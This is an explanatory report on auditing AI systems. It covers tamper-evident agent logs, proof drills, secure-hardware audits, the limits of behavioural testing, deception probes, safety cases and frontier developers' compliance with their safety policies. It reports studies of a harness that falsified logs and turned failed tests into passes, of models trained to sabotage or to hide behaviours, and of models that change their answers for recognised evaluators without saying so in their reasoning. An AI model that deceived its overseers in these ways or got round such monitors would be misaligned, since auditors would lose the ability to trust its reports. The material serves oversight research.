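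None of these methods reveals an event that the agent never logged. If the agent sends an email without writing an entry, the next entry takes the next number, and every hash and signature is still valid. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, although the system chains every entry and publishes regular summaries on a public blockchain.

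The software that runs an AI agent, known as a harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one harness to falsify its log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, it left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 falsified logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified software, 19 logs lacked calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues also had an AI model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software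 that wrote it.

Reading logs closely is not a reliable way to detect alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared the ledger with the log to find entries that were missing from the log and entries that didn't belong there. In 84 runs with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. In the unaltered logs, it found no false additions, and the omissions it reported were calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

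The comparison must be set up carefully because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the model. In an earlier set of runs, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when they allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. After the researchers added more exceptions, the checks flagged one. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

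Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the ledger of messages also recorded a pass. The ledger of programs held the test program's own exit code, so it exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The mail gateway is useful to an auditor for the same reason, since it records an email as it leaves the firm.

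### The proof drill

An organisation can test whether its records are adequate before an auditor or regulator asks for them. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Bouzoukas proposes a regular exercise in which a team reconstructs one real case that an AI system influenced, working from records within a set time. The time limit would depend on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses. Regulators could ask for the same reconstruction in a routine examination or after a complaint.

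The resulting case file has four parts. For the hypothetical employer, a file on one rejected applicant might look like this:

| Part of the file | What it contains | For one rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Input, output, action and any human edits, all with times | The application, the score, the reviewer's entry and the rejection email |
| The system in force | Model version, instructions, key settings and approvals for changes | The version of the scoring model and the cut-off score on that day |
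| What the result relied on | The inputs that shaped the outcome, and their sources | The résumé, and the summary of it that the software produced |
| Who was accountable, and what followed | The responsible person, the checks, monitoring data and reasons for later changes | The head of recruitment, that month's override rate and any later change to the cut-off |

Passing a drill on one random case is weak evidence about the employer's other cases. By the formula for clean samples, one successful reconstruction leaves an upper bound of 95% on the share of cases that the employer couldn't reconstruct. Even twelve successful monthly drills would leave a bound of 22%.

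Failing a drill can be much more informative than passing one. If the employer can't establish the cut-off score on 14 March because nobody records changes to it, it can't do so for anyone else it rejected that day. A single drill can expose a gap that affects thousands of applicants. Bouzoukas treats an incomplete file as a sign of a weak control that the organisation should fix and retest, rather than as proof of wrongdoing. In Zhao's terms, an incomplete file makes a claim about that case undecidable. A complete file can contradict a claim, for instance by showing that the rejection email was sent before the review.

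A firm that expects drills will also rehearse for them. This does no harm if the firm prepares by keeping better records, which is the purpose of the drills, but it is a problem if the firm chooses an easy case or its staff write the missing records after the request arrives, since they could easily write a convincing reviewer's note in three days.

An examiner can make this harder by choosing the case at random from the mail server's record of rejections. Compliance guidance described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends creating each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end. If the employer had deposited its log's latest hash with an outsider every night, the examiner could detect a note that somebody later added to an old log. But the deposit wouldn't expose a false note that the reviewer wrote on the day of the event.

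Bouzoukas reports no results from real drills, so it is unclear how many organisations would pass one.

### What the records can't settle

The records for tx-19 show that someone signed in as a particular user and approved a recipient and a file, but not that this person opened the file, understood it or thought about whether the recipient should have it. The person behind tx-23, by contrast, may have known exactly what they were sending and used the wrong button. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records can't establish what the approver understood or who is legally responsible. To get evidence of understanding, the firm would have to test its approvers, for example with planted emails that they should refuse.

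An agent's reasons are also hard to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately record only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy concerns, and that model providers may forbid customers to log them. Such traces could help an engineer find a fault, but as evidence they are the agent's own account of its reasoning, which a separate system such as a mail gateway can't confirm.

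Even an independent record covers only what passes through the system that keeps it. If the agent uploads a document to a file-sharing site, the mail gateway doesn't record the upload. The firm would need another gateway for web traffic, or would have to block the agent from using any route except mail.

### Storage and privacy

Logging takes fairly little time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds of delay and 512 bytes of storage per event in their system, and publishing the summaries cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Nian and colleagues cite a tool they developed themselves, which checks each action against the firm's policies before the agent carries it out and then signs a record of it. The tool added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They note that independent replication would strengthen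 their case. The second record, the ledger used to check the logs, takes more space. In the third set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the ledger had to be 1.08 times as large as the logs, and the version they stored was 2.78 times as large.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to detailed logging than storage is. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a log of an email agent's work collects personal data in a record designed to resist deletion, often for years. Encryption helps only partly, because whoever holds the key, usually the organisation under audit, can still read the data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a detailed log is also an attractive target for thieves.

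European data protection authorities have warned against logging too much. The French authority, CNIL (2021), advises organisations to keep logs for six months to a year, store them apart from the main system and avoid copying the processed data into them. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging excessive information about people's erasure requests, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, the Spanish authority accepts that agents' logs help auditors but warns that they could enable "hyper-surveillance" of users.

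These limits restrict what auditors can check later. If the firm deletes its March 2026 logs after a year, a customer who asks in summer 2027 about an email from that month will get the verdict "undecidable". The firm can reduce this problem by erasing the contents of old entries but keeping their hashes. In the system described in *aiAuthZ*, an auditor can still verify the hash chain after such an erasure and confirm that the system made a decision and what it decided.

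A firm can also keep the contents but disclose very little of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a firm can open three of 1,000 events for an auditor and keep the rest closed. This protection works only if the auditor accepts that limit. The event keys are derived from a single batch key, and an authority that compels the firm to hand over that key can read the whole batch.

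The simplest protection is to record less. To check P-7, an auditor needs the recipient, the attachment's hash, the permission and the times, but not the text of the email. A firm that writes its claim first can record only the fields that claim requires.

### Audits in secure hardware

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about tests of an AI model. The vendor of the employer's scoring software won't hand over its model, and an auditor may not want the vendor to see the test questions, since the vendor could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read.

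The computer starts a known piece of software inside the sealed environment. The hardware signs a hash of that software so the vendor and the auditor can each verify what is running. The vendor then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and data. The software runs the test and publishes the result with a hardware signature over the hashes of the model, the test program and the data. Later, a customer can use the model in a similar environment and receive a signature with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the tested model.

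A working chip signs the hashes of what ran inside it, so its signature is a different kind of evidence from a manager's attestation, which can describe a test that never took place. The employer would also notice if an update changed the scoring model from the version the auditor had tested, because any change to the model changes its hash.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran three standard tests on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had to compress the model to fit the available memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, so its results only approximate how the full model behaves.

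Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). That is about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a similar processor without the protection, and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected processor with the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

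Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such environments. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but would give thieves more places to steal the model from.

The signature is equally valid whether the test is good or bad. If the auditor fills a fairness test with twenty easy applications, the hardware will still sign the result.

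## Can testing the AI system replace documents?

The hypothetical employer could ignore its vendor's paperwork and test the scoring software. It would assemble a few thousand realistic applications, decide beforehand which ones deserve an interview, run them through the software and count the mistakes. This is a behavioural test, which judges an AI system by its outputs or actions on chosen inputs.

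Behavioural tests have some advantages over documents. The tester obtains the evidence directly, which the PCAOB ranks above evidence obtained indirectly, and a second tester can repeat the test. Tests can also reveal faults that the developer doesn't know about and so hasn't documented. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit methods of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so they were about as easy to catch as a saboteur can be.

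### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose an auditor wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in no more than 1 case in 10,000. If no test fails, the number of tests *n* must satisfy (1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.05, so the auditor needs about 30,000 tests. If one test fails, the auditor needs about 47,400 tests in total to support the same limit.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 300 applications and makes 100 slightly reworded copies of each, the result is much closer to 300 tests than to 30,000.

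A much looser limit is enough for many uses. The employer might accept an error rate below 1%, which takes 300 error-free tests to show. But if an AI agent takes a million actions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day, and some might be impossible to undo.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

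Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. But in an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A company that has one AI model check another's work should expect a similar problem, since their training text may largely overlap.

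Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. Hiring software is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because a vendor can score 30,000 applications quickly. But deciding the right answers is slow, and would take a recruiter 2,000 hours at four minutes per application.

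Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or start with strong reasons to trust it.

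Computers have become much faster since then, so testers can simulate far more use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps, but point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. They also reject the idea that their work sets one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

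### Chosen inputs and one version

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. If the employer tests only with tidy two-page résumés, 30,000 clean results provide very little evidence of how the system will treat an applicant who sends a scanned, handwritten one. Testers can add unusual cases, but only the ones they think of.

A clean result also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The safe course is to start counting again after every change. For a vendor that updates its model monthly, that would mean more than a million tests over three years. To count January's tests towards February's version, the vendor would need a way to measure how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini knew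 of no convincing measure for ordinary software, and a small amount of extra training can change a language model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

Even worrying behavior in a test is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, its relevance to real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit.

### Models that recognise the tester

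In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. They presented Claude with 280 users through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. The users were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of those people, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. They asked the same questions for each user. Claude made choices in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would stick to them, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

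Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI people than with members of the public. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues repeated the key comparison on 24 models from several companies. Reported confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

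These effects are small, and Claude refused requests from well-known AI people about as often as it refused anyone else's. Recognising a person is also different from recognising a test. The study mostly measured answers to fixed questions rather than performance on important tasks. There was no effect in a pilot task with more objective answers, where the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. So the study gives an auditor little reason to distrust a count of rejected applications, but more reason to distrust a model's answers about itself when the auditor writes from a safety organisation's email address.

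More troublingly, the effect is becoming harder to see. Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning mentioned who the user was in 30% of cases. For the newer Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share was below 2%, yet both still changed their answers. Not every new model follows this pattern, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's reasoning mentioned the user in 63% of cases. But with some current models, an auditor who checks the reasoning for signs that the model recognised someone will almost always find nothing.

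Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and wants auditors to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. The employer can partly address both concerns by mixing test applications, with ordinary names and addresses, into a normal day's batch. This lets the employer choose difficult cases while leaving few signs that they are tests.

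### Can a test show that a model has no hidden objective?

A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without revealing it, such as favouring one country's interests. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't rule one out, because a model can hide its aim during the test. The test results would look the same whether or not the model had a hidden objective, and the agent's own log in Zhao's example has the same limitation.

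Seth and Sankarapu use the term *audit gap* for the difference between the access to a model that a law's evidence presupposes and the access that independent verifiers can get. They coded 21 governance instruments, including laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks:

| Code | Can independent verifiers check the claims? | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Routinely for some claims, partly for others | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
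| Amber | Partly, or with special access arrangements | 16 |
| Red | Not with the access they have now | 3 (the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB-53 on frontier developers, and SB-1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law) |
| No code | – | 1 (a United Nations resolution) |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text, and their discussion mentions four red rows although the table has three. They also depart from their own definition when they code SB-53. In their account, the law accepts developers' tests and documents as evidence. Outside evaluators can already get that kind of access, so by the definition the gap should be small. They code the law red anyway, because such evidence couldn't show that a model has no hidden objectives.

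That gap between the evidence and the claim matters only if the law requires the claim. By their own summary, SB-53 explicitly requires a developer to report serious incidents and how it assessed catastrophic risk. The requirement to show that hidden objectives are absent is their inference about what would make the risk report meaningful. They concede that many of these instruments may deliberately require a documented process instead of a verified outcome.

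Their argument about testing doesn't depend on the coding, though. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for verifying limits on bias and robustness, and for showing that a model *has* a capability. If a model writes one working cyberattack, it can write cyberattacks, but a hundred failures might only mean that the testers prompted it poorly.

Bias is a less clear-cut case than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. A model that behaved differently during tests could pass a bias test too. Tests are good evidence about bias in a résumé scorer largely because there is little reason to think the scorer would detect that it was being tested.

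A test can also be useful without being conclusive, and its usefulness depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would fail it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this with 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue.

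Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit would catch 58% of such models and never accuse an innocent one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

The clean audit more than halves the auditor's suspicion but falls far short of ruling out a hidden objective. The 58% figure is also a weak basis for judging real models, because the investigator knew there was something to find and the best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, though, and a stronger model might find more.

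### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from the model's internals. In their pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model refuses to help make bioweapons, and supports it with three analyses. The first uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the model should refuse a prompt from the numbers the model computes while processing it. The developer also identifies the parts of the model it needs in order to refuse, and shows that this mechanism appeared during safety training. An outside verifier repeats all three analyses inside sealed hardware and publishes the result even if the analyses fail. Using three analyses makes it harder for a developer to pass by gaming one of them.

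Refusal is an odd example, because a tester can check for it by prompting the model. The pilot covers only claims that a verifier can settle with a set of test cases. It therefore doesn't cover the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, the claim that made internal evidence seem necessary.

The pass mark for probes may also be too low. Seth and Sankarapu require an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one at least 95% of the time. They rely on a study in which probes with AUROCs of 0.96 or more caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. But *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught only 18.9% of the cases in which an AI agent had falsified something when set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when set to 2%. That probe read one model's internals as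 that model replayed another model's work, so a probe on the deceiving model itself might do better. Even so, a verifier should set a minimum detection rate at a stated rate of false alarms, because a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch most cases at that rate.

How well a probe works also depends heavily on its set-up. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception did better than a general one, which helps if the auditor knows what kind to look for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception. An auditor would therefore have little reason to rely on a detector, even if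 it did work.

More recent work is somewhat encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, but that direct comparisons with monitors that read only a model's text have had mixed results. Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench* as a sign that internal evidence is becoming practical, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools using model internals did worse than the best tools without them. One tool that used internals, meant to make the model more honest, cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

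Seth and Sankarapu propose that, if the pilot fails, governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support. That seems right, and governments could start now with claims about hidden objectives.

### What the developer's records add

Test results alone don't include everything a customer needs to judge how much they prove. Suppose a vendor reports that its model passed all 100 tests. A model that fails 3% of the time has only a 5% chance of doing that. But if the vendor tested 20 versions, all with that failure rate, there is a 62% chance that at least one passed every test, and the vendor could publish that result alone. To judge whether the result was luck, the customer needs a list of every test the vendor ran.

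The vendor's records can also show whether the vendor trained the model on the test questions, which faults earlier versions had, and whether a manager approved the release despite a bad result. A customer might not learn any of this from testing the system, even after years of testing.

But the vendor writes these records about itself, so they have the same weaknesses as other internal documents. It can leave embarrassing tests off a list, and even a tamper-evident log wouldn't reveal tests that staff ran on another machine. Chiodo, as quoted by Krywko, thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He probably exaggerates, but a vendor can script a report more easily than it can script an engineer's answers about why version 12 failed.

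Accurate records of good practice also support only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Adding a long failure-free test to this record makes the observer more confident, but not dramatically. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a standard that recommends stricter practices for more critical software, still hadn't agreed on what following it implied about a system's reliability.

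### Joining the two in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The writer of a safety case states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence for each is good enough. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several types of evidence that an AI safety case can use, including experiments, expert judgement and data from real use.

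The hypothetical employer could write a short one. Its main claim is that in March, the hiring process wrongly rejected no more than 1% of qualified applicants for warehouse jobs.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants | It rejected 36 of 1,000 realistic test applications from qualified people | Behavioural test |
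| Reviewers overturn at least 80% of these wrong rejections | They overturned 172 of 200 planted ones | Test of the staff |
| Every rejection gets a review before the email goes out | The mail server's list of rejection emails matches the review log | Comparison of two records |
| The employer used the tested version and cut-off score all month | The change log, and the hash of the model | Employer's and vendor's records |
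| The test applications and planted errors resemble real ones | A description of how recruiters wrote them | Employer's word, until an outsider compares them with real cases |

If the software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants and reviewers miss 20% of those errors, 1% of qualified applicants remain wrongly rejected (5% × 20%). Each test result meets its limit at 95% confidence, so we can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

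The first two rows alone would support a claim about test applications. The employer also needs the other three to make a claim about the people who applied in March. If nobody recorded changes to the cut-off score, the software test might apply to a setting that the employer had stopped using.

A critic can also use the format to find weak points. The weakest here is the last row. Applications that confuse the software, such as those with unfamiliar foreign degrees, may also confuse people. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, reviewers would miss more than 20% of the real ones, and the main claim could be false.

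Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can still become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision managers have already made. They think safety cases for frontier AI are at risk of this because most focus on the moment of release. These cases argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. In aviation, they write, a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the argument. They want AI developers to start the safety case before building the system and keep updating it until they retire the system.

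Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's concern still has some merit, because a team that has to argue for a conclusion has little incentive to look for evidence against it, though an outside reviewer can help.

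Anthropic has published documents close to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions is very low but "not fully negligible". The company released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

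METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and broadly agreed with Anthropic but disputed one step in the argument. METR thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, which would weaken their results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. A second METR review (2026) describes the private evidence Anthropic supplied, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages the company had removed from the public report. Other readers have to rely on METR's judgement of those passages.

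## Do frontier AI developers' written safety policies match their conduct?

Frontier developers publish policies on how they will test their models and which safeguards they will use. The training, testing and release decisions that these policies govern happen inside the company, so most outsiders who compare policy with conduct rely on what the company publishes. A few have read internal records and interviewed staff, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

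### Scores based on public documents

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept the commitments.

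The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. For instance, companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams". To score the point for this, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met these criteria.

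Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Since companies earned about half of the available points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. So even with written criteria, it was often unclear whether a company had kept its promise.

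The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The abstract is probably right, because the company scores in the results section average at most 16.7%.

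Wang and colleagues gave a point when they found a document good enough to support the claim and a zero when they didn't, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises. A company could guard its weights very well and publish nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish this information. Some points were also easy to get.

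| What the company promised | Who scored | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To mark AI-made audio and images | 14 companies scored 100% | Many of them make no audio or image models |
| To join a forum for sharing information | All 16, as members of a US government consortium | Whether they share anything about risks there |
| To protect children | Meta, for a partnership with two child-safety organisations | How much this helps, since encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation |
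| To run a programme that detects insider threats | Anthropic was the only company to mention one in its security standard | Whether other companies have one and don't discuss it |

The researchers gave a company credit for constructive steps even if it also did things that contradicted those steps. This rule helped them score vague promises consistently, but it also means the company's conduct could get worse without its score falling.

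The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed earlier also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these companies' business practices fit the commitments better. But the largest AI developers may score higher because they publish more, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The Forum also issues technical reports, partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

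Scoring conduct would require different material, which for red-teaming would be dated test results and the changes engineers made because of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also recommend that companies report what they did, for example within six months, but someone would still have to check those reports.

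### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, compared a single OpenAI release, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, with a single rule in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That rule requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from doing things like deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it. The group argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

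OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule. The company said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

This reply is about what the rule means, not which safeguards OpenAI used. If a high cybersecurity rating alone triggers the safeguards, the Midas Project has a strong case. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the case depends on how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex is, which the framework's readers would need OpenAI's tests to judge. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

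The clarification is weak evidence for OpenAI's reading because the company already knew which safeguards the model had when it published it. Zhao's advice to agree on a decision rule before anyone reads the logs is meant to prevent this kind of argument. OpenAI may well have read its rule this way from the start. Drafts or internal messages from before the release could show that, but outsiders don't have them.

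In the safety report, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. That rating was cautious, but it protects people only through the safeguards that follow from it, and the dispute is about those safeguards.

A similar argument followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The framework also has a higher level, "Critical", which calls for safeguards before development can continue. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, read the framework the same way. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that classification and whether it planned to have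 Critical-level safeguards before going further, neither of which an outsider can determine from the framework alone.

### Lapses that the company reports itself

Sometimes a company's conduct departs from its policy without its managers knowing. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models. The Next Web covered one of the report's disclosures under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on rud.is.

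Scoring Anthropic's public documents before August couldn't have revealed that the filters were off in contractors' chats, since the company believed they were on. An operating test could have revealed it if the auditor had sampled the right chats. A sample of any size drawn only from customers' chats would have missed the fault. The auditor would have needed to list every route by which people reach the model and sample a few chats from each.

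Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a fault that nobody outside the company seems to have known about. The disclosure is fairly strong evidence that the lapse happened, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. But readers can't use it to estimate how many other lapses there are, because Anthropic can report only the ones it has found.

A company can also make its policy match its conduct by changing the policy. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons. It also concluded that the models don't meet the new threshold, so an auditor who checked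 only the current policy would find no breach.

The new wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic lists the changes near the start of the report so readers can compare the versions. But the rewording gives auditors a reason to keep every dated version of a safety policy and to ask, for each change, whether the company's models were close to the old limit at the time.

Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, of part of its risk assessment. An auditor would treat that review as internal evidence because Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can demand an outside review of these assessments, but had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

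### What METR found at Anthropic

One section of Anthropic's risk reports covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. If each model helps build the next one, capabilities could grow faster than the company can develop safeguards.

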